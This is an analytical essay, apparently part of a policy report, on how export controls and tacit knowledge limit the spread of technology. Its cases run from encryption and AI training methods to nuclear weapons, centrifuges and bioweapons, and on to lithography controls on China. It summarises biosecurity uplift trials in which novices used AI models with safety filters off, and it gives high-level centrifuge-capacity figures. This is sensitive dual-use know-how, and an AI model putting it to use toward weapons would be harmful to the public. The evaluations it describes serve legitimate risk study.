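The export controls on encryption worked because a few American companies dominated the world software market. These companies made more than half of their sales abroad and had to build security into a product from the start. They did not want to maintain two versions, so many sold the weaker one to everybody. This let the government limit encryption at home without asking Congress to do so. The committee also concluded that the controls had slowed the use of cryptography worldwide, although it could not separate their effect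 from that of a lack of interest in security, since few Americans used encryption either.

The controls had little effect on the major powers, which used ciphers of their own design, some of them unbreakable for practical purposes. The controls' main effect was probably to make strong encryption harder to get for ordinary foreign firms, officials and individuals. A small group with one competent member could download PGP, but most people, including most people of interest to intelligence agencies, use whatever comes with their computer.

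Washington gave ground in steps, which Grimmett sets out:

| Year | What companies could export |
|---|---|
| 1992 | Mass-market software with 40-bit keys, after a quick review |
| 1996 | 56-bit keys, if the company promised to build within two years a system that let authorities recover keys |
| 1998 | 56-bit keys without that promise, after one review |
| 2000 | Keys of any length to most non-government customers, after one review |

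Each concession came late. By the time 56-bit encryption became freely exportable, customers wanted 128-bit, which cost no more to provide. Online commerce had made encryption necessary for banks and shops, and American firms were losing business to foreign ones. Hoffman and colleagues cite Brokat, a German company that won half of the European market for internet banking software after offering stronger encryption than German banks could get in American browsers. Programmers around the world had begun to develop open-source software together, so there was often no single manufacturer to license. European governments became less willing to follow the United States after learning about Echelon, an American-led interception network that they suspected of commercial spying. By 1999 a bill to loosen the controls had passed five committees of the House of Representatives, and in September the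 Clinton administration gave in before a vote could force it to.

Some control over encryption survived where there was still someone to regulate. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) lists review of products before sale, reports after export, and licences for sales of strong encryption to foreign governments and armed forces. Governments have since had similar trouble with other software. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates export controls, added "intrusion software", which is used to break into computers. Security researchers and companies feared that the rule would hamper their work, and Bromley and Maletta report that the United States delayed applying it and pressed for changes to the text.

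### What an AI algorithm is

The algorithms behind an AI model include its architecture, training recipe and optimiser. The architecture is the arrangement of calculations that turns an input into an output. The training recipe covers how large the model is, which data it sees, in what order and proportions, and what kinds of practice it does afterwards. The optimiser is the rule that adjusts the model's weights after each batch of errors. The simplest optimiser changes each weight w to w − ηg, where g measures how fast the error grows as w increases and η is a small step size. Better optimisers use the history of g to choose the step.

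An algorithm that saves a company millions of dollars in computation may take only a few lines of code, so it is harder to withhold than a model's weights, which fill a very large file. But unlike the encryption program PGP, which ran on any personal computer, a method for training a leading model is of little use without the chips to carry it out. A leaked method therefore mainly helps states and large companies, while a small group would gain much more from the finished weights.

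Whether anyone can still control a method depends on who knows it. Google researchers published the transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, in 2017, and no government can withdraw it now. Researchers at several companies know other methods that remain unpublished, so one company's secrecy protects little unless the others also keep those methods secret. Only a method that a single company has found and kept to itself resembles the sole-source case in which the Corson panel thought restriction could work. Neither outsiders nor the company itself can usually tell whether an unpublished method is exclusive, because rivals do not announce what they have found.

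US export law does not restrict most AI methods. Cremean (2025), in *AI Export Controls*, a student article in a law journal, argues that controls on AI software would mostly be ineffective and that agencies have held back for this reason. The statute requires agencies to consider whether a technology is being developed abroad, how a control would affect American development, and whether it would limit the technology's spread. The encryption rules of the late 1990s would have done poorly on all three. So in practice, companies decide which AI methods to keep secret, and they do so to protect their business.

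### How methods pass between laboratories

Leading American companies have published less since 2023. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, released that March, left out the model's size, training data, training method and the computation used, citing competition and safety. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun to delay strategically important papers on generative AI by six months. Outsiders can't count the papers these companies never wrote, so it is hard to say how much research has gone unpublished.

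Companies outside the United States, particularly in China, have kept publishing their methods, which limits what American secrecy can achieve. Publication also spreads methods between the two countries. Keller Jordan, an American researcher, described an optimiser called Muon online in late 2024. By July 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot AI had adapted it to train Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion weights, and had published its changes.

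Methods also spread when researchers change jobs. The eight Google researchers who introduced the transformer had all left the company by 2023, most of them to start or join other AI companies, and in 2025 Meta hired a group of researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic for a new laboratory. California, where many of these companies have their offices, refuses to enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Trade-secret law forbids departing researchers to take files, and in principle to pass on secret methods, but a former employer can rarely prove that an idea someone suggests in a new job came from the old one. Researchers also remember which experiments failed, and that knowledge can save a rival as much money as a successful method.

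Releasing a product gives competitors information even if the company doesn't explain how it works. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering. It hid most of the model's reasoning and did not publish the training method. But anyone could see that the approach worked, and OpenAI's charts showed that results improved with more training and more time to think. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model with comparable abilities on many tests, and published its training method. DeepSeek may already have been working on this approach, and it may have learned something from the outputs of other companies' models.

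That is only one case, and it favours the view that secrecy is futile. Broader evidence measures what AI systems can do, not whether the methods behind them have spread. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months, and concludes that technological leads in AI do not last. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites a memo leaked from Google in 2023, which claimed that the leading laboratories had "no moat", meaning nothing to stop a rival from catching up.

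The gap looks larger on difficult tasks. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a joint test by British and American government institutes in July 2026 of Kimi K3, a later Moonshot model. The test used 41 recent flaws in software that runs inside web browsers. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choosing on the target, the most serious kind of break-in, while the best closed models did so on about twenty of the flaws. This is only one benchmark, and the closed models ran without their usual safeguards. The result also doesn't show whether Moonshot lacked the methods, the chips or the data.

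### How much a better method is worth

Researchers measure progress in methods by algorithmic efficiency, which compares the computation needed to reach the same level of ability at different times. If producing a model took 100 units of computation last year and better methods now produce an equally able one with 25, efficiency has risen fourfold.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months, an efficiency gain of roughly 3 times per year. Another estimate puts the gain at about 6 times per year, with a range from 1 (no gain) to 50. For followers matching an ability that a leader has already shown, estimates run from 16 to 60 times per year.

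Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Epoch tracked how well models predict text, where scores are easy to compare across years. Tests of wider abilities also reflect improvements made after the main training run, which can raise a model's scores a great deal with little extra computation. Companies no longer disclose how much computation they use, so outsiders have to guess, and small errors in the guesses for two models can multiply into a large error in the ratio. These errors alone could produce a range as wide as 1 to 50.

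The catch-up figures are higher for another reason. The first company to reach an ability often uses more computation than necessary because it doesn't know the most efficient method. Followers know that the goal is reachable, and they can use methods published in the meantime, choose better data and train on the earlier model's outputs, which is called distillation. The estimates also tend to select the follower that used the least computation. A gain of 16 to 60 times therefore includes both new inventions and the spread of old ones, so it doesn't measure how fast a leader discovers new methods.

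Suppose training a model with a certain ability first takes 10^26 operations, the threshold that BIS used for model weights in January 2025. A year later it would take about 3 × 10^25 if algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year, and under 2 × 10^24 if they become 60 times as efficient. At either rate, a fixed threshold would soon stop catching models with that ability. Better methods have not made the leading models cheap, because companies use the savings to train more ambitious ones. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of leading models grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year.

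### Are unpublished methods worth guarding?

Those who think algorithms can be kept from spreading can point to the same numbers. If methods improve threefold in a year, a company that is a year ahead gets as much from its chips as a rival gets from three times as many. A country that restricts chip exports but lets its methods leak undoes part of the restriction, and a rival short of chips has the most to gain from efficient methods. The field moves so quickly that even six months of exclusive use may be worth protecting.

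But most of the ways that methods leak are hard to stop. A government would have to restrict what researchers publish and where they work, and it might gain a few months before another laboratory found the same method or published it. Restrictions could drive away foreign researchers, on whom American laboratories depend. They would also keep useful methods from academics and smaller companies, much as limits on key length left American users with weak encryption.

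Much of the argument therefore depends on how long exclusivity lasts, and there is little public evidence on that. Outsiders can study only the secrets that got out, so the record makes secrecy look weaker than it is. Secrecy probably works better for the details of a recipe, such as the exact mixture of data and the settings that failed, than for its central idea, which a single conversation or a product can reveal.

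The least burdensome precautions seem the most defensible. A company can limit which employees see the full training method, and it can delay a paper without restricting anyone's freedom to publish elsewhere. Encryption controls worked for as long as they did because officials could regulate finished products from a small number of American vendors. A general licensing rule for AI algorithms would be much harder to enforce, because a training method can spread without a vendor.

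## Why is know-how harder to pass on than instructions?

Written instructions leave things out. Sometimes the writer omits details on purpose, as when an AI company keeps parts of a training recipe secret. But often the writer cannot put a skill into words or does not realise that a detail matters. The philosopher Michael Polanyi, who introduced the idea of tacit knowledge, observed in 1966 that people can know more than they can tell. If that holds for weapons and advanced machines, a government that loses control of a document may still have some protection against misuse, because the reader may need a teacher.

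### Copying a laser

In the early 1970s the British sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories trying to build the TEA laser, a gas laser that produced powerful pulses from fairly cheap parts. A Canadian defence laboratory had announced the design in 1970. Collins interviewed British groups that tried to copy it and found that none had succeeded from written sources alone. Every group with a working laser had dealt personally with people who already had one. Advice from someone who had not built a working laser did not help, and some groups failed even with good contacts.

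One hidden difficulty, Collins later explained, was that the wire joining a capacitor to one of the laser's electrodes had to be short, which nobody knew at first. The early builders had mounted their heavy capacitors in an awkward position that happened to keep the wire short, so visitors who copied the layout got it right without knowing why. Someone working from a circuit diagram, which does not show how long the wires should be, might put the capacitors somewhere more convenient and build a laser that did not work.

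This barrier did not last. Once physicists understood the wire, they could write the rule down, and companies soon sold finished TEA lasers. Collins studied a few laboratories in the first years of a new device, when know-how is probably scarcest.

### Can a country forget how to build a bomb?

In 1995 the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi applied the same idea to nuclear weapons. American designers told them in interviews that computer programs only approximate what happens in a nuclear explosion, so a designer has to judge when to trust them. New designers took years to acquire this judgement, from older colleagues and from comparing their predictions with test results. MacKenzie and Spinardi reasoned that if designing and testing stopped for long enough, the last people with this judgement would retire, and their successors could not recover it from the files. In that sense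 the world could "uninvent" nuclear weapons, although a determined state could invent them again. The United States had already stopped its test explosions in 1992.

MacKenzie and Spinardi also looked at how nuclear weapons had spread. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, but the Soviet Union still needed four years after the war to test a copy. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, but Britain took more than five years from its decision in January 1947 to its first test, compared with about three for the Americans. These comparisons are weaker evidence than they look, because both countries also had to build reactors and plutonium plants, and Britain had little money. Livermore's Nth Country experiment also counts against a strong version of the argument, since physicists with no weapons training produced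 a credible design from library sources. But they did not have to manufacture it, and a crude fission bomb requires less judgement than a compact modern warhead.

The United States later lost know-how by accident. Fogbank is the code name of a secret material in several American warheads, including the submarine-launched W76. Workers at the Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, stopped making it in 1989. When the government decided to refurbish the W76, it needed more. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that the weapons agency had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left. Engineers built a new plant and followed the records they had, but the material came out wrong.

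According to Los Alamos, one of the original ingredients had contained an impurity that the final product depended on, and a modern cleaning step removed it. The workers of the 1980s did not know the impurity mattered, so even the retired staff could not have explained it. The auditors estimated that the trouble cost about $69 million and caused a delay of a year or more.

The Fogbank case supports MacKenzie and Spinardi's point about the limits of written records. It gives less support to the idea that a technology can be uninvented, since a rich weapons agency recovered the process within a few years. A poor state or a small group with the same incomplete recipe would have been much less likely to find the impurity.

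### Plans without people

Centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, are a better-documented case of plans obtained without the people who designed them. According to Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan stole plans from Urenco, a European nuclear fuel consortium, for a design it had already abandoned. The plans were incomplete and inaccurate, and did not explain why the designers had chosen particular materials or dimensions. Pakistan dropped its own simpler design for the stolen one and took about six years to make it work, whereas countries that developed their own simple centrifuges took two years on average.

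Khan's network then sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Khan said that Iran and Libya lacked the infrastructure, trained people and know-how to use it. All the centrifuges used the same parts, so Western intelligence agencies could follow orders and shipments, and they also infiltrated the network. Montgomery concludes that these plans slowed the recipients down, but that may go too far, because nobody knows how fast they would have moved without Khan. North Korea chose a better Pakistani design and was probably making the parts itself by 2009, and Iran eventually ran thousands of centrifuges.

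In her 2014 book *Barriers to Bioweapons*, the political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that a recipe and a culture of the right organism are not enough to make a biological weapon. Many people have assumed they are, because such weapons seem to need fewer factories. Living organisms behave differently when the equipment, scale or handling changes, so a procedure that works in one place often fails in another. When the Soviet Union built a plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan to mass-produce anthrax, it sent written procedures and experienced staff from existing facilities, but production still took years to get right.

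Ouagrham-Gormley also thinks that organisation matters as much as individual skill. Teams maintain know-how by talking to each other, which secrecy and fear of punishment disrupt. Iraq's programme, whose best-known scientist had trained in Britain, produced large amounts of crude liquid agent but had difficulty with more advanced forms. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with a lot of money and several science graduates, sprayed what it believed were biological weapons in and around Tokyo in the early 1990s without killing anyone. Its anthrax was a vaccine strain that does not cause the disease.

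The cult failed partly because of a mistake that a good adviser could have corrected in a sentence. It did better with chemistry, and its impure sarin killed 13 people on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001 came from an army microbiologist with decades of experience. These cases fit Ouagrham-Gormley's view that skill matters, but they also mean that export controls do not address the danger from people who already have the skill.

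### The Bucy report

In the 1970s, the Defense Department asked a panel of its advisers which exports most helped the Soviet bloc to catch up. J. Fred Bucy, a senior executive at the electronics company Texas Instruments, led the panel, whose report was the Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976). Subcommittees studied airframes, jet engines, scientific instruments and semiconductor devices. All four concluded that design and manufacturing know-how, which the panel described as "the detail of how to do things", mattered far more than applied research or finished products.

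The panel wanted officials to concentrate on three categories of export:

- Collections of design and manufacturing information that come with substantial teaching. These could transfer almost the whole of current American practice in a fairly short time.
- "Keystone" equipment for making, inspecting or testing products. This means the one specialised machine that completes a production line whose other machines anyone can buy.
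- Products that come with detailed information on operating, applying or maintaining them, such as large computers and jet engines.

It then ranked 17 ways of passing on technology. The most effective were active ones, in which the supplier works with the recipient for years and answers questions as they arise. The turnkey factory, a complete plant that the supplier hands over ready to run, ranked first.

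| Effectiveness | Ways of transfer |
|---|---|
| High (control tightly) | Turnkey factories; licences with extensive teaching; joint ventures; technical exchanges with continuing contact; training in advanced fields |
| Fairly high | Processing equipment with know-how; engineering documents; consulting; licences with know-how |
| Moderate | Documented proposals; processing equipment without know-how; commercial visits |
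| Low (decontrol) | Licences without know-how; products without operating and maintenance data; undocumented proposals; sales literature; trade exhibits |

The panel admitted that the exact order was arbitrary, but the four subcommittees agreed closely. Teaching worked best when the recipient had a clear goal, competent people and good supporting industry, and the panel thought the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe had all of these. It doubted that engineers could usually learn current manufacturing methods by taking a product apart. So it advised judging a product by what the buyer could do with it, and giving little weight to the buyer's promises about how they would use it.

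The panel was so cautious about know-how because its release is irreversible. A government can refuse spare parts for a machine, but it cannot take back a skill, and the recipient can build further advances on it. The panel therefore rejected end-use promises and inspections as protection for know-how. It advised officials to deny every key element of a breakthrough. For ordinary improvements, which a rival would soon make for itself, it advised them to weigh the rival's immediate gain against how soon it would catch up anyway.

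The panel assumed that officials had limited time. In the mid-1970s the export office received more than 200 licence requests a day, and the panel thought the office spent too much effort reviewing harmless sales and too little controlling teaching. It wanted a much shorter list of controlled products. The Defense Department later developed its enormous list of militarily critical technologies from this advice.

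The panel based its report on the findings of four subcommittees, whose members were mostly executives from companies such as Boeing, General Electric, Intel and Hewlett-Packard. These companies sold the kinds of products that the panel wanted to release from control. Stricter rules on know-how might also have protected them from competitors, since the panel complained that some companies sold know-how that others in the same industry considered proprietary. These interests don't make the advice wrong, and nine of the panel's own 15 members were government officials, mostly from the Defense Department. But buyers and independent scholars seem to have had little say.

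The panel's choice of evidence probably mattered more. The panel considered only the kinds of transfer that industrial firms encountered, which left out theft. In 1981 a KGB officer began giving French intelligence thousands of documents on a huge Soviet effort to steal Western technology, and Gus Weiss, who had sat on Bucy's panel, helped plan the American response. The panel may also have underrated copying. Soviet engineers had already built a family of computers that imitated IBM's System/360, although these arrived years after the originals, which partly supports the panel's view.

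The panel was also thinking about Communist states that wanted whole industries. A small group has no use for a turnkey factory and may get what it needs from a finished product or a clear recipe, both of which rank low or in the middle.

### What governments can control

Governments cannot inspect what a person knows, but they can regulate some teaching. *Examining intangible controls* (Stewart, 2016), a King's College London study, describes the main tools. Visa vetting lets officials refuse a student or researcher before any teaching starts. Britain had one of the most systematic schemes, which mainly covered certain postgraduate courses. Other states have been reluctant to copy the American deemed-export rule because of the paperwork. Some countries also control technical assistance, such as training and consulting, when the provider knows, or officials have told them, that it will help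 a weapons programme. British law forbids citizens, even abroad, to help another country acquire uranium enrichment.

These rules work best when few people have the skill and the authorities know who they are. Weapons scientists usually meet both conditions, because most have worked for a government. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia set up a centre in Moscow that paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research, so they would have less reason to sell their skills abroad. Commercial skills are harder to contain. AI researchers change employers freely, and the Dutch company ASML could not stop some of its former engineers from working on lithography in China.

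Servicing contracts can strengthen or weaken a control. A supplier's engineer who explains a repair passes on know-how, which is why the Defense Science Board included maintenance information in its third category. But an engineer who makes the repair without explaining it keeps the customer dependent, and a government can later order the supplier to stop making repairs. That control lasts until the customer's staff learn to do the repairs themselves.

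Stewart also examined Chinese attempts to make carbon fibre, a light material used in aircraft and centrifuges. Chinese companies legally bought foreign equipment, took over foreign firms and hired consultants. By 2016, common industrial grades were still the only ones they could make in more than small batches, because they had to combine all the elements of production and improve step by step. They have since begun making higher grades, so the lack of know-how seems to have delayed them by some years.

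### Does AI remove the barrier?

By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models. But answering a question about a failed experiment is different from helping a beginner avoid the failure, so an AI model may not be a good substitute for a teacher, even if it is cheaper and available at any hour.

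Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested that help directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Half could use only the internet, and the rest could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to choose. The tasks stood in for building a virus from its genetic sequence, but the virus produced was harmless. The main measure was whether a participant could grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce the virus.

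Four of the 77 participants with AI (5.2 per cent) managed all three, against five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The group with AI succeeded more often at growing cells (69 against 55 per cent, just short of statistical significance) and did so about six days sooner. After seeing the results, the researchers pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that a novice with AI was about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The 95 per cent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have moderately reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it.

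The trial was too small for such a hard set of tasks. Its designers had expected 19 per cent of the internet group to finish, but so few did that the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. The participants also had a fully equipped laboratory and the necessary materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. But they could not study at home, and two in five of those with AI never showed the models a picture of what they were doing.

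Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. Watching someone's hands may teach sterile technique better than reading about it, much as visiting a working laser taught more than reading an article. But more than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without a teacher, which the researchers had not expected because people usually learn this skill from a mentor.

Lack of manual skill does not explain all the failures. Working with colleagues at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and at RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the trial's laboratory notebooks and AI conversations in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* They looked at the DNA assembly task, in which participants first had to choose the right pieces from a set, a step that needs no manual skill. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having asked for the right pieces,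 but many had also asked for wrong ones. By their last attempt, only 29 were using a combination and a method that could have worked. Of those, 12 (41 per cent) succeeded, about twice the success rate among everyone who had requested materials. The 29 may have been the more able participants, so this figure probably overstates how well the average novice would do. But bad advice from the models caused some of the problems, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes.

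Scientists at SecureBio, including Mak, also think the barrier has always been exaggerated. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) separate routine laboratory work from expert judgement. They estimate that a beginner can learn to pipette or keep samples sterile in days with supervision and weeks without it, while diagnosing a new kind of failure takes years of experience. They argue that the simplest route to biological harm needs only routine skills. The trial's results support them on growing cells but much less on the whole sequence, which about 94 per cent of participants failed to complete. Ouagrham-Gormley's cases are also mainly about judgement and teamwork in large programmes, so the two sides may partly be describing different weapons.

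No comparable public trial with the models of 2026 seems to have appeared yet. Reflection, an American AI developer, mentions early-stage wet-lab trials, in which people handle real materials, in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). So far it has published only a small written exercise, in which novices planned the reconstruction of a virus with help from either its own model, Beam, or the Chinese model Kimi K3. Beam's users scored lower on a list of 14 things a workable plan should contain. Nobody tried the plans in a laboratory, so the exercise cannot show whether either model makes up for missing skill.

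AI already helps a good deal with work that stays on a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) cites a study in which novices with AI were about four times as accurate on a set of biological problems as novices with only the internet. Some laboratory work is also becoming computer work. In an experiment for *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for AI agents, a model wrote instructions that a liquid-handling robot used to assemble DNA successfully. Such a robot replaces some manual skill, although somebody still has to buy it and set it up. Stewart found a similar limit in 3D printing, where the design comes as a file but the operator needs experience to adjust the printer to the material.

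These changes would probably affect small groups and states differently. Chan and colleagues expect lone attackers to gain information and help with troubleshooting but still be short of practical skill. They expect organised groups to pool their members' abilities and use the information better. A state gains proportionally less because it already employs specialists, but it also has the laboratories and equipment to apply even a modest improvement.

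## How well do controls on manufacturing tools work?

A government that wants to keep a rival short of chips may find it easier to withhold lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon, than the chips themselves. Few companies can build these machines, so officials have few sellers to watch. Customers order long in advance, which gives officials time to object. A machine can weigh 180 tons, so it is much harder to smuggle than chips that fit in a coat pocket. The largest machines travel in dozens of containers, and the seller's engineers spend months assembling them in the customer's factory, so the seller knows where each one is. Smugglers would struggle to do that assembly themselves, whereas smuggled chips are ready to use. Once a machine is installed, the customer needs parts, software and repairs for as long as it runs.

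Such a machine is an example of the Bucy panel's "keystone" equipment, and Soviet buyers seem to have shared the panel's view of its value. According to a CIA account reprinted in the Congressional Research Service's *Technology Transfer and National Security Issues* (1982), they bought large quantities of Western chipmaking equipment over ten years, partly through dummy companies in the West, and quickly used it to build a military microelectronics industry. The CIA had some reason to stress the danger, since the Reagan administration was proposing stricter controls.

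No small group is going to run a chip factory, so controls on such machines are mainly a way of slowing states.

### Toshiba and Kongsberg

In 1981 Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company Toshiba, agreed to sell the Soviet Union four very large milling machines for shaping ship propellers. Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the computers that controlled them. The machines could move a cutting tool along nine axes. Western navies tracked Soviet submarines by sound, and a more precisely curved propeller makes less noise, so the machines could help make the submarines harder to detect.

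CoCom, the committee that coordinated Western allies' export controls, did not allow such a sale. Toshiba Machine got its licence by telling Japanese officials it was selling a simpler two-axis model for civilian use. The machines went to a shipyard in Leningrad. At the end of 1985 an employee of the trading company that had handled the deal wrote to CoCom about it, but Toshiba Machine denied the story and Japanese officials at first accepted the denial. The affair became public in 1987, and the next year the US Congress banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company for three years.

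The machines' size and the seller's close involvement gave no protection in this case because the seller was breaking the rule. Four machines were also enough, because a milling machine keeps making propellers for decades, whereas a leak of a few hundred chips gives the buyer only those chips.

It is less clear how much damage the sale did. Soviet submarines had begun to get quieter before the machines arrived, and John Walker, an American sailor who spied for Moscow, had probably told the Soviet navy how easily the Americans could hear its submarines. Norwegian police reported later in 1987 that companies in other allied countries, including France, had sold the Soviet Union similar machines. If so, companies had been getting around CoCom's control for years before someone reported the Toshiba sale.

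### Can states build their own centrifuges?

The Soviet Union still needed a foreign seller, but a state may be able to build uranium centrifuges without one. A centrifuge spins uranium gas in a tube so that the slightly heavier atoms drift towards the wall. Many machines linked together gradually raise the share of the lighter atoms that a bomb needs.

Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that nearly every state could build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help and without materials that export controls could cover. He bases this on the history of centrifuge development in about twenty countries. Existing policies would not have stopped those programmes, according to MIT News' *3 Questions*. Citing Kemp's work, Milan (2025) writes in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* that a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could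 build a plant that made enough uranium for one bomb a year. The plant would fit in a school cafeteria, run on one diesel generator and cost perhaps $20 million.

Basic centrifuges are very inefficient, but a state can make up for that by using more of them. Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units, and a bomb takes roughly 5,000 of them. NEI Magazine's *Tracking the technology* puts the early machines at one unit a year or less, and the best later ones, made of carbon fibre, at close to 100. So about 5,000 crude centrifuges or about 50 excellent ones could produce the same bomb's worth of uranium in a year.

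The record of imported programmes looks quite different. According to Montgomery, A. Q. Khan's designs both slowed the buyers and exposed them. British and American intelligence followed one shipment from the factory to the German-owned ship *BBC China*, which they intercepted in 2003. What they learned about the equipment later helped them sabotage Iran's plant with the Stuxnet computer virus. The size of the aluminium tubes North Korea ordered also revealed its programme, but governments made poor use of the clue.

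Kemp and Montgomery disagree less than this suggests. States usually import a centrifuge because they find it hard to make one, so the importers' slow progress is weak evidence of how fast a competent state could move on its own. Controls on parts seem to have worked best by alerting governments to weapons programs, which they can't do when a state makes its own parts. Kemp adds that a secret centrifuge plant is extremely hard to detect, and suggests that governments should pay more attention to why states want a bomb. Montgomery's evidence supports that suggestion. Sweden, Japan and several other capable countries looked into nuclear weapons and stopped, apparently because they lacked a strong enough reason to continue.

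### What a lithography machine does

Chipmaking is harder for a buyer who can get only crude machines, because they can't make the same product just by taking longer. A lithography machine works a little like a slide projector that shrinks the picture instead of enlarging it. It shines light through a patterned mask, or bounces it off one, and focuses the image on a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating. Other machines then etch the pattern into the wafer or add material to it. An advanced chip needs dozens of layers, and each must line up with the one below to within a few nanometres (millionths of a millimetre).

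The smallest line that a machine can print in one exposure is roughly k × λ / NA, where λ is the wavelength of the light and NA, the numerical aperture, describes how wide a cone of light the optics can focus. The factor k depends on the chipmaker's skill and rarely falls much below 0.3, the value used in this table.

| Machine | λ | NA | Smallest line | Makers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry deep ultraviolet (DUV) | 193 nm | 0.93 | about 62 nm | ASML, Nikon, Canon |
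| Immersion DUV | 193 nm | 1.35 | about 43 nm | ASML, Nikon |
| Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | about 12 nm | ASML |

Immersion machines put a layer of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the numerical aperture. EUV machines shorten the wavelength instead, which makes them much harder to build. Air and glass absorb the light, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors. It produces the light by firing lasers at droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second. The German company Carl Zeiss makes the mirrors, and each one takes months. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) puts the price of an EUV machine at about $250 million. ASML, the Dutch company that makes all EUV machines, had a working prototype in 2001, but its customers sold no chips made this way until 2019.

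A chipmaker without EUV can still print finer lines by multiple patterning, which means exposing the same layer several times with the pattern slightly shifted. Chipmakers in China can therefore make "7 nm" chips on immersion machines. (These names label generations of chips and no longer measure any part of them.)

### The restrictions since 2019

The United States makes no advanced lithography machines, so it has depended on the Dutch and Japanese governments to restrict them. American companies lead in other chipmaking tools, and the Dutch company ASML uses American components in its lithography machines, so the US government has some legal authority over those machines.

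| Date | Government | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Netherlands | Under American pressure, withholds the licence ASML needs to ship an EUV machine to China |
| December 2020 | United States | Requires licences for exports to SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, but continues to approve many sales |
| October 2022 | United States | Restricts tools for advanced chip factories in China, and work by Americans in them |
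| July 2023 | Japan | Requires licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment |
| September 2023 | Netherlands | Requires licences for the better immersion DUV machines |
| October 2023 | United States | Extends its rules to some older ASML immersion machines bound for advanced Chinese factories |
| September 2024 | Netherlands | Takes over the licensing of those older machines |
| December 2024 | United States | Adds 24 kinds of tools and 140 organisations, but exempts Dutch and Japanese exports from its new rule on foreign-made tools |

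The American rules also contain a test of foreign availability. Under corrections published by the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024), officials should normally refuse a licence for a restricted tool going to China. If an unrestricted tool does the same job, they should decide case by case, because a refusal may then do nothing for national security. The corrections also added EUV masks to one of the controls, because the agency had left them out by mistake.

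In April 2026 members of Congress introduced the MATCH Act, which would go much further. The original version covered every immersion DUV machine, whatever its performance, and maintenance of those already in China. It gave allies 150 days to adopt similar rules before the United States enforced its own. A House committee voted 36 to 8 that month for a narrower version, but neither chamber had passed the bill by mid-October, according to The Vanguard USA's *ASML CFO says MATCH Act bill would backfire on China*. In November the Dutch government formally rejected the bill as an intrusion on Dutch sovereignty (IO+, *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls*, 2026).

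### What China bought in the meantime

ASML says it has never sold an EUV machine to a customer in China. The control on EUV machines has held completely, at least for whole machines.

Controls on DUV machines have worked less well. They came in stages, with plenty of warning, and Chinese companies bought heavily between stages. In October 2025 the US House Select Committee on the CCP, which investigates competition with China, reported that Chinese chipmakers had spent $38 billion in 2024 with the five largest toolmakers. This was 66 per cent more than in 2022, and the sales broke no law, according to ARY News' *US lawmakers call for broader ban on chipmaking tool sales to China*. China provided 36 per cent of 2024 revenue at ASML and at the American company Applied Materials, and 44 per cent at Japan's Tokyo Electron, according to Caixin Global's *US House panel urges tighter curbs on chip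 equipment exports to China* (2025). In its report, *Selling the Forges of the Future*, the committee also said that most of the immersion machines ASML sold in 2024 went to China.

China continued to buy DUV machines, spending more than $13 billion on them from 2024 to early 2026, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). More than 300 ASML machines now operate in the country, and the memory-chip companies CXMT and YMTC have reportedly stored enough DUV machines for three years of expansion. ASML expected China to provide about 20 per cent of its sales in 2026, down from 33 per cent in 2025, but the Chinese share of its machine sales rose from 14 to 23 per cent between the second and third quarters.

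### Advanced chips from older machines

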